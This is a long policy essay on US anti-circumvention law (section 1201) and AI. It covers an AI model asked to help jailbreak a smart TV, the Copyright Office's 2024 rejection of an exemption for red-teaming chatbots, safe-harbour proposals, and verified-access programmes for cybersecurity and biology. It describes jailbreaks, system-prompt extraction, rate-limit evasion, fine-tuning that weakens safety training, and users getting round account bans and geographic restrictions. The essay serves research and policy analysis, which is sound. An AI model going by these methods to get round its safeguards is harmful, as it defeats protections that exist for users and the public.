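The best argument for the tool bans is that a tool, unlike an exemption, has no conditions attached. A program that lets the professor take her forty seconds also lets a student copy the whole film, and the seller has no practical way to tell which of them bought it. Most people can't break a lock without help, so keeping tools scarce prevents more copying than threatening to sue individuals does. Copyright owners can also find and sue one supplier more easily than ten thousand users.

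Supporters of exemptions reply that the bans on supplying tools limit a public right to people with technical skill. A patient who needs data from her own glucose monitor may be unable to write a program to extract it. The bans also reduce piracy less than their defenders hope, because tools circulate anonymously and from countries where American law is hard to enforce. The companies that stay out of the market are the law-abiding ones, which would test their products and offer support.

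The case for the tool ban is strong where one lock protects films or games that people would otherwise buy, but weak where the lock protects only the firmware that came with the device. Someone who unlocks a phone still has to pay for calls, and jailbreaking a router gives its owner nothing to pirate. Congress could let the Librarian permit tools for particular classes after checking what else each tool would open. A tool for smart TVs might qualify if it left the streaming services' own locks intact, but a tool for consoles probably wouldn't.

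The Office's 2017 proposal on assistance is more modest and easier to defend. A helper who works on one customer's device can see what it is and what she wants to do with it, and he doesn't have to leave her with a tool she can use on something else. Congress accepted much the same reasoning when it let phone owners direct another person to unlock their phones. The Office's accounts of later rounds give no sign that this harmed the market for phone software.

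### A model asked to help with a smart TV

Suppose a user tells an AI model that she owns a smart TV and wants to install a free photo-display app that the manufacturer's store doesn't carry. Her purpose fits the exemption. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) reports that the group has applied to renew it, and the Register intends to recommend renewal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The user may therefore act, but the company that runs the model has no exemption from the tool bans. Its legal position depends on what the model gives her:

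| The model's response | Closest description | Risk under the tool bans |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the exemption and its conditions | Advice | Very low |
| Directions to an installation option that the manufacturer provides | Advice | Very low, because the copyright owner has authorised it |
| Detailed steps for breaking the lock on her model of TV | Advice or assistance | Unclear; a copyright owner might call it a service |
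| Control of her computer to break the lock for her | Assistance | Unclear; the Office has not settled when help becomes trafficking |
| A working program that breaks the lock | Tool | Highest; her exemption is no defence for the supplier |

Congress wrote section 1201 in 1998, and it does not specifically address programs that write other programs on request. An AI company could argue that it designed its model for thousands of purposes and that circumvention is a trivial one. A copyright owner would reply that the relevant product is the program the model wrote, which has only one use. The company could also argue that it is only explaining something, and free-speech law probably protects an explanation better than working code. The courts that upheld the tool bans focused on what circumvention code does when someone runs it.

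The answer might be different for a phone, because the 2014 Act lets another person unlock it at the owner's direction. A company whose model did the unlocking could cite the Act. But the Act's clause on helpers does not mention the tool bans, so the company would still have to argue that permission to help is also a defence to them.

AI companies' published rules give their models only general guidance here. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies prohibited breaching another person's system and attempting to infringe other people's intellectual property. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, says they should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them.

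Rules like these don't resolve the smart TV request. Installing a lawfully obtained app probably infringes nobody's copyright, and the user owns the TV, so she isn't breaching another person's system. But section 1201 depends on whether the copyright owner has authorised her to get past the lock, not on who owns the TV. A model that applied only the general rules might write the program without noticing the tool bans, while a more cautious one might see the word "jailbreak" and refuse to discuss the subject.

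Refusing altogether would be a mistake. The model can explain the exemption, suggest looking for an installation option the manufacturer supports, and help her check the app's licence. It can also help her write the app, which isn't a circumvention tool. Its answer should change if she wants the app to play subscription films without a subscription, since that doesn't meet the exemption's purpose clause, or if the device is a game console, since no exemption lets her jailbreak one.

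Whether the model should also write the lock-breaking program is a question for the company's lawyers, and reasonable lawyers could disagree. The potential harm from one photo app is tiny, but the company would be offering the same service to millions of people, probably for money, and a wilful violation for profit can be a crime. A company that declines for this reason should record this as a legal limit on what it supplies, separately from its judgements about dangerous requests. Otherwise its staff may train the model to be suspicious of TV owners who ask for this kind of help.

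It would make little sense for an AI company to separate permission from means in its own rules. Under section 1201, the Librarian grants the permission and somebody else has to supply the tool, but an AI company controls both. When its policy lets a hospital administrator test whether a patch works, the model's answer is often the tool she needs. If a classifier blocks every useful answer, she has permission but no tool, like the TV owner. The company should therefore check that each exception in its policy covers the help a user needs to do what the exception permits.

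When the law does prevent the model from supplying a tool, the model should tell the user so. It can explain that the exemption may cover her project but that the law restricts who can provide the program. A bare refusal would probably lead her to think the project itself was illegal.

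## The 2024 petition to exempt AI research

In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office considered whether an AI model's safeguards are digital locks. Researchers wanted to test chatbots for bias and harmful answers, which often means getting past the safeguards, and they feared that section 1201 made this illegal. The Register recommended against an exemption, partly because she thought the law probably didn't forbid the research. She found that the researchers' real difficulty was that AI companies could close their accounts, which no exemption would prevent.

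### From bias to trustworthiness

The petitioner, Jonathan Weiss, asked permission to get past the locks on generative AI models, which produce text, images and other content. He limited his request to research on bias, such as answers that treat people differently because of their race or gender.

The Hacking Policy Council, a coalition of companies that campaigns for legal protection of security research, soon asked for a wider exemption that would cover research into "trustworthiness". It defined this as testing for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs. HackerOne, whose clients pay outsiders to report flaws in their systems, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported an exemption along these lines. Weiss then endorsed the wider version himself.

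The Council took most of its wording from the exemption for good-faith security research, including the conditions on the purpose of the research, the safety of the environment where it is done, and the use of its findings. Supporters wanted a separate exemption because the existing one is about security flaws, and a model can steer Black tenants away from good housing without having any.

The Justice Department's computer crime section sided with researchers, as it had over the security exemption. In a letter quoted by NTIA (2024), it argued that research into harmful outputs could protect the public much as security research had. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support.

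The opponents included trade associations for the film, music, news and video game industries, and ACT, an association of app developers. The two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs also objected. Manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device that runs AI might permit people to break the locks on films. A lawyer for the entertainment and news groups said it could cover "any computer under the sun". Opponents also thought an exemption was premature while Congress and federal agencies were still working on AI policy. They said supporters had not identified a lock that prevented the research. In their view, the companies' terms of use were holding researchers back, and the Copyright Office has no power over those terms.

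### Narrowing the class to online services

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register narrowed the class before applying the legal test, to generative AI systems that a company runs on its own servers and offers over the internet, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. All the evidence of obstacles concerned services like these. Supporters also cited research on models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, but gave no example of a researcher who had trouble testing one. One of their own papers said independent research was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could run them on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

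Narrowing the class dealt with the worry about disc players but also exposed a flaw in the Council's draft. The Council had copied a condition from the security exemption that requires researchers either to acquire a device lawfully or to get permission from the system's owner or operator. That suits someone who tests an insulin pump or a hospital network. But researchers can't acquire ChatGPT, so they would need the operator's permission, and the researchers who needed help were those whose work the operator didn't want. If the operator authorises a test of its own software, the researcher isn't circumventing anything and doesn't need an exemption.

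The Register was more generous about the purpose of the research. In one study, researchers had used much the same methods to test models on each of thirteen subjects from OpenAI's list of prohibited uses, from malware to legal advice. She therefore treated trustworthiness research as a single category, although Weiss had begun with bias alone.

### Would the research infringe copyright?

An AI service combines many programs, including the interface, the filters, the code that counts a user's requests, and the model. Copyright probably protects at least some of them, but it is less clear which ones a researcher accesses by typing a question. Nobody had settled whether copyright protects a model, and a user may never access the model itself, because other programs carry messages to and from it. The Register called the evidence on this point thin, but she didn't need to resolve the question.

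The Register of Copyrights found that if the research did involve copying, all four fair-use factors favoured it. Researchers publish findings about how the software behaves, the software is functional, and they copy very little of it. A paper about a chatbot's biases doesn't replace the chatbot. Opponents warned that researchers would expose films and other creative works, but this objection mostly concerned testing disc players, which were no longer in the class.

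### Which safeguards are access controls?

Supporters named three kinds of barrier: accounts, rate limits, and safeguards on a model's output. Section 1201 applies only if access requires information or a process that the copyright owner has authorised, and the researcher disables or bypasses that requirement.

A password check is a standard example of an access control, and a researcher who hacked a login system could violate the ban. But the petition's supporters described people who signed up normally and then broke the terms of service, or who opened a new account after a suspension. Both groups logged in with valid passwords. Most federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user had no right to them. In a 2004 New York case, for example, a company used somebody else's password to enter a rival's online service.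 The court agreed that the password system was an access control but found no circumvention.

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts. It pointed out that, under the opposite view, anyone who opened a new account after a website suspended them might violate section 1201, which carries criminal penalties in some cases.

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. The Register found that it isn't an access control, because it relies on users to hold back and doesn't require a key. Some researchers deal with the limit by waiting longer between requests, which OpenAI's documentation recommends. Others send requests from different network addresses. The Register had little evidence about this second method, but she cited a court that rejected a similar claim in 2016, when a website blocked visitors from certain networks but stayed open to everyone else. NTIA also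 concluded that rate limits aren't access controls, because they take effect only after the user has gained access to the software.

The safeguards on a model's answers were the hardest to classify. The Register sorted them into filters that check messages to or from the model, hidden instructions that the company adds to the user's message, and training that makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. Researchers test all three with model jailbreaks.

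She gave two reasons why jailbreaking a model probably isn't circumvention. First, the safeguards don't require anything like a key, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. Second, the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt. The filters still run and the training is still in place, so the researcher hasn't disabled anything. The researcher has defeated the purpose of the safeguard, but any consequences come from how the company interprets its terms of service.

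The Register also noted how often safeguards make mistakes. In one test, a filter blocked 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests, but also 2 to 5 per cent of helpful ones. Mistakes alone are a weak argument that safeguards are not access controls, since DVD encryption is easy to break and still counts as one. Her better argument is that a chatbot's user needs no authorised key to get an answer, while a DVD player needs a licensed key to show the film.

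Some researchers also weaken a model's safety training by training the model further on their own data. The Register doubted that this was circumvention either. A study that supporters cited had found that further training could weaken the safeguards even when its purpose was harmless, which is unusual for an access control.

NTIA disagreed about some model jailbreaks, citing the example of the system prompt, a company's hidden instructions to its model. Copyright may protect that text, and companies often train their models not to reveal it. If a researcher words a prompt so that the model prints it anyway, she has obtained a work that the safeguard blocked.

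NTIA's example is better than most in the record because it identifies both a work and something that hides it. It's still doubtful that the safeguard meets the statutory definition, since the company doesn't give any users a phrase that entitles them to read the system prompt. The example also covers only a small part of what researchers wanted to do. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse housing advice to Black tenants needs its answers about housing, not its system prompt. An exemption based on this example could reasonably have been limited to system prompts, but NTIA recommended one for trustworthiness research in general.

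### Why the ban was not the cause

The supporters would probably have lost even if some safeguards had counted as access controls. An exemption helps only if the ban is what prevents the research, and most of their evidence was about other obstacles. They complained that companies could suspend accounts, refuse to sell them more usage, change a model in the middle of a study, or not disclose which model was answering. Companies can do all of this because they run the models on their own servers.

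One study of model jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiments because Ernie was built mainly for Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. This is decent evidence that suspensions obstruct research, but the researchers never said they would have bypassed the suspensions if section 1201 had allowed it.

In another case, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen investigated whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts and finished the project. It banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees. The Register found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

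Supporters also said that fear of liability discouraged researchers, and more than 350 academics had signed an open letter about legal threats and suspensions. But nobody named a project that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201. The Register said she didn't always need examples of threatened lawsuits, but their absence mattered here because she already doubted that a company could bring such a claim.

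NTIA found the statements about fear more persuasive. It argued that a researcher can have two reasons to be afraid, and might accept the risk of breaching a contract but not the potentially much larger liability under section 1201. The Register had accepted similar reasoning in 2021, when she removed the condition that security researchers comply with every other law.

NTIA is right that the ban can cause harm even when terms of service are also restrictive, but its argument depends on section 1201 applying to the research. There was little doubt in 2021 that breaking the lock on a device was circumvention, whereas in 2024 the Register thought researchers' fear of section 1201 was probably mistaken. An official can correct that kind of mistake by explaining the law.

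She also thought an exemption might do harm. If the Librarian exempted good-faith researchers, people might conclude that everyone else who got past a chatbot's safeguards was breaking the law, including a user who rewords a question after a refusal. AI companies risk the same misunderstanding when they write exceptions. If a policy expressly lets accredited researchers ask about bias, the people training the model could teach it to refuse everyone else, even if nobody intended that.

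NTIA's draft left out the condition on lawful acquisition or permission, so it fit online services better. The Register said she would have had serious reservations about it. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had obtained lawfully, whereas this one would have protected people who used a company's servers against its wishes. A researcher who ruins an insulin pump has already paid for it, but an AI company pays to produce each answer, and heavy testing might make it harder to offer free or cheap access to everyone else.

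As an alternative, NTIA suggested reading the existing security exemption to include some trustworthiness research, reasoning that a discriminatory answer is a security or safety flaw. The Register declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and she wasn't sure the evidence would have supported doing so. The exemption's requirement of lawful acquisition or permission would also have excluded most of the research in question.

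The Librarian adopted all of the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

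### How much of a win was the denial?

Supporters had reason to call the denial a partial win. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to state clearly if it didn't consider the safeguards access controls, and NTIA had pressed for the same clarity. The Register then went through the safeguards one by one.

In some ways her finding is better for researchers than an exemption. It doesn't expire after three years, and it doesn't depend on a researcher's motives or use of the results. It may also help people who write software for testing chatbots. An exemption wouldn't protect them from the bans on supplying tools, but if a safeguard isn't an access control, a program that gets past it isn't a tool for breaking one.

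But the finding is only the Office's opinion, and a court could disagree. The Register wrote that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply to the conduct in the record, and added that she was not approving that conduct. A company that wanted to sue over a leaked system prompt could cite NTIA's contrary view. The finding may also cover less as technology changes. If a company puts a capability behind an identity check, as in a trusted access programme, hacking that check is much closer to breaking a password system.

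Most of a researcher's other risks are the same as before:

| Risk | Effect of the Register's finding | What an exemption would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under section 1201 | Less likely to succeed, but a court could disagree | A defence for three years, if she met the conditions |
| Claim or charge under the federal hacking statute | No direct effect | No defence |
| Lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | No effect | No defence |
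| Loss of her account | No effect | No protection |

Courts have reduced the risk from the hacking statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court warned that a broad reading of the statute would make criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies. A year earlier, *Sandvig v. Barr* involved researchers who planned to give false information to job websites to test them for discrimination. A federal court concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the statute. The ruling is encouraging for people who study bias in chatbots.

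A researcher is in a weaker position once the company has told her to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the hacking statute because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Someone who opens a third account after two bans might face the same argument. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers doesn't bind private companies, and it may not cover research on bias.

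Losing an account is the most likely of these outcomes, and a company can close one without going to court. Academics told the Office that this risk alone may deter researchers, who often need the same account for other work.

The case shows that legal immunity does not guarantee access. A researcher who owns an insulin pump and knows how to open its software can begin as soon as the law permits it, but one who studies a chatbot also needs the company to keep giving her access. If the company cuts her off, legal immunity is of little use to her.

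### Safe harbours from AI companies

In March 2024, while the petition was pending, more than twenty researchers led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. The paper asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and reported problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that work (a technical safe harbour).

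In a paper that supporters of the petition had submitted, Longpre and his colleagues warned that legal protection would not stop suspensions. The Register quoted that warning as evidence that section 1201 wasn't the main obstacle, which helped defeat the petition.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a company's automated systems may detect only that an account is producing prohibited material, not whether the user is a researcher or an attacker. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, and that anyone suspended should get a proper appeal. It opposed letting companies alone choose who could test their products, because they might favour people who were unlikely to embarrass them.

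A safe harbour that lets the company judge a researcher's good faith is least reliable when the findings are most embarrassing. After Southen published his first results, Midjourney changed its terms to threaten users who tried to violate intellectual property rights. It might well have decided that he was acting in bad faith, although his work was plainly of public interest.

Since then, companies have mostly given researchers only limited permission to test their models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could defeat their safeguards against help with biological weapons. These programmes let researchers attempt things for which they might otherwise have lost their accounts. But the companies chose the subject and the participants, and OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement. Neither programme would have helped someone who wanted to publish a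 study of racial bias.

HackerOne published a more general template, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. Authorisation matters because liability under the hacking statute depends on it. But the promise covers only the company's own systems, and many businesses build products on another company's model. HackerOne had raised this problem in the copyright proceeding, noting that a model's developer might welcome research while the businesses running the model did not.

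European officials have obtained a broader promise through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules. This resembles both halves of Longpre's proposal, though signing is voluntary and companies assess the evaluators' applications themselves. In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it does not give outside researchers a right to test the developers' systems.

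An AI company that wants outside testing should make both promises and ensure that the staff who enforce its rules know about them. A policy permitting AI red teaming does little good if the company's software keeps suspending the accounts of people who do it. The company should also let someone independent review disputed suspensions. It can reasonably limit how many requests a researcher sends and exclude tests that put other users' data at risk or produce usable instructions for a weapon.

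### Another chance in 2027?

The Register invited supporters to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 was harming AI research. Petitions were due in August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office grouped them into ten classes in October. Gayed names six: captioning, disc playback, repair, two for video games, and one for removing smart TV software that recognises what people are watching. None of the six is for AI research, but one of the other four could be, since Gayed doesn't name them and the Office's summary page names only the repair class. If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption, researchers will probably have to wait for the round that ends in 2030.

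Some AI researchers will benefit from exemptions that the Register already intends to recommend renewing. According to Gayed, the Office told a publishers' association that the exemption for academics who analyse large collections of films and books lets them compile data sets to train AI models. The security exemption can also protect someone who looks for flaws in AI software on a device she owns. Neither exemption would have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's accounts.

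## Written permissions and verified access in AI usage policies

A copyright exemption cannot stop an AI company from closing a researcher's account, so what she may do with a chatbot depends mostly on the company's rules. Some permissions, written into the usage policy and the model specification, apply to everyone. For riskier work, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, companies now also run trusted access programmes for people they have vetted.

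### Bans, conditions and exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* starts with prohibitions that apply to all users. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms. Some prohibitions have no exceptions for a user's job or reason, including the bans on using Claude to design a biological weapon, make a pathogen more transmissible or produce sexual material involving children. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, but it doesn't list which restrictions it could change.

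Other prohibitions depend on consent. Users may not look for flaws in a computer system without its owner's authorisation, but they may do lawful security research on systems they own or operate, with the owner's permission, or under a bug bounty (a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws). The hospital administrator who wants exploit code to check a patch on her own servers therefore complies with the policy. Like the copyright exemption for security research, the policy sets conditions on her conduct, not her credentials.

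For medical, legal, hiring and similar advice, Anthropic regulates how people use the answer. A qualified person must review a recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. A business can skip the human review if the decision is wholly favourable to that person, such as paying an insurance claim in full. This exception is sensible because the review exists to catch harmful mistakes, and paying a claim in full is unlikely to harm the claimant.

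OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies were much shorter but also made some uses conditional. They banned tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, and national security work unless OpenAI had approved it. They also banned "unsolicited safety testing", which many of the researchers in the 2024 copyright proceeding wanted to do.

Google took a different approach in its December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. After listing the bans, it said it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. This clause can cover cases nobody foresaw, but users can't tell in advance whether it covers theirs.

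### What customers and users can change

Many refusals are defaults that can be changed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system in which "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the operator's limits. For example, a publisher of crime novels could allow violent scenes, and a bank could limit the model to discussing banking. An operator can also give its users permissions up to the level of its own.

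An operator usually doesn't have to explain its instructions, but the model should require more context as the potential harm rises. It can follow an instruction to avoid emotionally difficult topics without an explanation. It should follow an instruction to discuss how to acquire illegal guns only if something else in the context supports it. It should never produce sexual material involving minors, even if the operator says it needs the material to train software that detects such abuse.

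The model should also be more careful with instructions that loosen its restrictions than with instructions that tighten them. If a user pastes in a message, supposedly from the operator, that tells the model not to swear, the model can comply without checking, because it would do so for any user. If the pasted message lifts a restriction instead, the model should trust it no more than it trusts the user.

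The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a similar hierarchy. Neither developers nor users could override the root rules at the top, which included the ban on sexual content involving minors. Developers and users could change many of the defaults below those rules, but developers took priority when the two conflicted.

### What a stated profession is worth

A user may say she is a nurse who needs to know about overdoses, and the model can't check whether she is one. Askell and colleagues think it should answer, with appropriate care, if nothing in the operator's instructions or the wider context makes her claim implausible. The operator can settle the matter by telling the model to trust what users say about their occupations.

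They give two reasons why an unverified claim should count. It can make an innocent explanation more likely, and if the user lied, part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to her. But the model should also consider what would happen if the claim were false, and it can decline if the result would be bad enough, even though this particular user may be honest. The model can therefore tell a user who says she is a doctor the maximum doses of a medicine, but it can't tell a user who says she is a virologist how to make a virus deadlier.

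A claim's value as evidence depends on how often attackers make it. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 requests for exploit code come from attackers. Suppose a fifth of the honest users mention a security job, but four-fifths of the attackers claim to have one because they have read online that it helps. Then 1,980 honest users and 80 attackers make the claim. Attackers make up almost 4 per cent of the people who claim the job, but only 0.25 per cent of those who don't. A model that released exploit code to anyone who claimed the job would favour the group with the higher share of attackers.

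A user who lies to an AI model to get its help deserves blame for the harm she does, but blaming her doesn't protect the hospital she attacks, which weakens the argument about responsibility. For dangerous requests, the AI company needs evidence that is harder to fake than a claim typed in a chat.

### Listed rules or case-by-case judgement

A company can list the requests its model should refuse, or train the model to weigh each request on its merits. Anthropic mostly favours judgement. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and that users find it harder to argue a model out of a rule. They mainly object that rules don't cover every situation and can defeat their own purpose when a model follows them rigidly.

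In its newer constitution, Anthropic worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn a general habit of protecting itself instead of helping the user. Anthropic would keep firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. The Decoder reported that the document was a fundamental departure from the earlier constitution, which was basically a list of principles.

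Anthropic's usage policy used to contain various exceptions for police software, such as back-office tools. In its *Usage Policy Update*, the company admitted that these exceptions had sometimes made it hard to understand which uses it permitted. It rewrote the passage without changing what it allowed.

Critics of Claude's constitution mostly object that outsiders can't predict or check the results. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* points out that businesses need reliability and find it hard to trust a model whose behaviour they can't explain. An Oxford page, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, summarises the law professor's view that the document offers concrete tools, such as defined terms and ranked priorities, but gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. In *Open Problems With Claude's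 Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the text should be easy to amend at this stage, but complains that it doesn't establish who must approve a change.

The model also receives guidance beyond the constitution. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the document, explains that the company may give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. The model should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness. The hospital administrator could therefore read the whole constitution without learning the guidance that decides her request.

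Anthropic went back to detailed rules when it built a biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. It started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company then rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that this cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which a safeguard stops Fable from answering, by about 85 per cent. Much of the drop came from changing the rules, because the original classifier blocked many harmless questions by design.

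The critics are right that a user who has to plan her work needs more than a promise of good judgement. If the administrator has booked an evening to test her servers, she needs to know beforehand whether the model will help. Judgement suits the many requests where a wrong answer does little damage and a list would need thousands of entries. For security and biology, companies should publish a list of what they allow and let the model use its judgement on everything else. The trusted access programmes already contain such lists.

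### Verified access for cybersecurity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its strongest model through Project Glasswing, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

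Anthropic also had a programme for ordinary security professionals, with a single level of access. In October it split the programme into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main proof | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID or business verification; a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
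| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing; background checks and other security controls | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity verification; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
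| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on the newest general models |

If the hospital administrator only wants to confirm that her patch worked, the lower tier may be enough, since Daybreak Blue includes patch validation and Defense Access includes validating vulnerabilities. But both companies put exploit development in a higher tier. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must show that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its testers' skill, such as certifications, public research or a redacted report.

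A large bank can produce all this in an afternoon, but a small hospital with one administrator probably can't. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, which helps the hospital only if it can afford to hire such a firm.

The two companies treat their newest models differently. OpenAI's latest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were released in November 2026 and keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users. Only Red reduces refusals on these models, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on these two. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users.

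Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model in every tier and limits the kind of work rather than access to the model. This is better for independent defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers with strong models do. But it makes the classifiers' task harder, because they must distinguish confirming a flaw from building an attack that uses it, and the two may need much of the same code.

Approval doesn't remove all the safeguards. Anthropic still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, and its usage policy still applies. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, except for some organisations that were already exempt. OpenAI doesn't grant exemptions from data retention automatically, and approved organisations have to turn on reduced refusals for particular users or projects.

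Both companies acknowledge that approved users still run into mistaken blocks. In a September support email, Anthropic (2026) told a customer that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the customer's status. For work covered by an approval, it offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that its team would review the specific block.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for businesses, explains that the company doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse. OpenAI thinks that vetting and its other safeguards together can greatly reduce the risk and let it offer stronger capabilities to more defenders.

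That is plausible, but it doesn't justify stricter defaults for everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the 9,900 honest users who want exploit code get verified, along with one of the 100 attackers. Attackers then make up only 0.1 per cent of the verified users, so the company can safely allow them more. Among the remaining users, the share of attackers rises only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and 8,910 are honest, so refusing them all is hardly easier to defend than before.

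### Verified access for biology

Biology programmes are stricter, and mostly closed to individuals. Applicants who want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to represent their organisation, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Their research must also fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI may approve uses ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

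The organisation must address the risk of misuse by its own staff, with measures such as access reviews and a named person responsible for oversight. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the organisation generally has to cover OpenAI's costs.

OpenAI also has a family of biology models, GPT-Rosalind. When it launched in April 2026, only qualified American businesses could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI made it available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

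OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which makes sense if it checks Research applicants more thoroughly before letting them in.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models will continue to block professional work in biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields must use the company's less powerful Opus models for now. The company is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and has enrolled its first participants.

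One incident shows why companies are wary. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group who had got round its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic didn't know whether they were trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Hiding the purpose is decent grounds for suspicion. Getting round a geographic restriction is weaker evidence, because an honest scientist in an excluded country might do it too.

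The case for dealing only with institutions is stronger in biology than in software security, because a mistake could kill people uninvolved in the experiment, and a university can lock up samples, supervise students and discipline staff. But an affiliation is only a rough sign of safe conduct, and requiring one excludes retired virologists as well as reckless amateurs with home laboratories.

### People who can't get verified

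Several independent researchers have complained on OpenAI's community forum about failed applications. One post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, comes from someone who works in security for a large company and wanted access for personal research. Persona, an outside firm, confirmed the applicant's identity, but OpenAI still reported that it couldn't verify the applicant or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately.

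*Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes the case of a user who had already been through the process once. In July 2026 OpenAI removed this user's access. Its email gave a lapsed paid plan as the only reason and said to contact support about any error, but support replied that it couldn't override the verification result. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, by a third user, documents that OpenAI's system still listed the account as eligible after marking the verification as failed. The user added that eligibility didn't guarantee approval.

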